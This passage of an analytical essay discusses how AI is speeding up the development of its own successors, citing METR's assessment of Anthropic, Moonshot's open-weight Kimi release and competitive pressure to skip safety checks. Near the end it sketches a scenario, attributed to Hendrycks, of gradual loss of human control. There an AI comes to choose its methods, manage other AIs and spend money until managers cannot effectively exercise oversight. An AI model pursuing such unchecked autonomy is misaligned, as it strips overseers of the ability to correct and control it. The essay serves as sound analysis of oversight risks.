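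Moonshot kept its position despite this sacrifice. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) notes that on December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all models with publicly available parameters on an index of general ability. Competition therefore leaves room for some restraint, at least when most customers don't need the missing ability. A pause is a much larger sacrifice because it delays every ability at once. Moonshot's restraint also did little to make the model harmless, since its score of 81% is still far above its predecessor's.

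### How much AI speeds up the building of its successors

The best public evidence on AI's role in building new AI comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

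If 80% of the acceleration means 80% of the added speed, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without the additional help from AI, instead of twice. That help would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

These figures are uncertain. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes models from other companies. Most of the tests have clear answers, so they may not represent research that requires more judgment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Competition between developers thus makes it harder for the public to judge how fast any of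 them is moving.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

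METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI R&D from continuing to accelerate over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes progress on well-defined tasks will carry over to the rest of the work. Some models did little better than chance at choosing between safety proposals, which is a reason to doubt that assumption, though their judgment could also improve quickly.

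Faster development also makes careful checking a greater competitive disadvantage. Suppose a developer spends one month checking each new model. If it builds a model every six months, checking takes up a sixth of the cycle. If AI shortens the whole cycle to three months but checking still takes one month, it takes up a third, and a competitor that skips the checks saves twice as large a share of each cycle.

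### What remains in human hands

Boudry and Friederich pointed out in their paper that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5. That example is less reassuring now that AI systems do a growing share of the work on their successors. But people still choose which training runs to pay for, which results count as success and which models to release. They also own the computers and can retrain a model or withdraw it from service. In Harris's terms, AI systems increasingly influence which successors are possible, while people still determine how many resources each one gets.

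Many people who want different things share the power to select AI systems. A safety team may reject a model that executives want to release, and customers may prefer a flattering model to an honest one. Investors decide which companies can afford the next round of training. Human decisions produce every part of the resulting mixture of rewards, but no one chooses the mixture as a whole.

Some of these decisions are also hard to reverse. Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and anyone with suitable computers can now copy the model or train it further. Moonshot can't recall those copies or stop someone from teaching them about cyberattacks again. People still control this model's reproduction, but Moonshot no longer does.

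People could also lose control without any system escaping. Hendrycks describes a company that checks its AI's work carefully at first, then drops the checks after months without an error because they slow the company down. It might next let the AI choose its own methods, manage other AI systems and spend money. Competitors would have to do the same or fall behind. Managers could still have the legal right to reject the AI's choice of successor, but they might no longer know enough to use that right.
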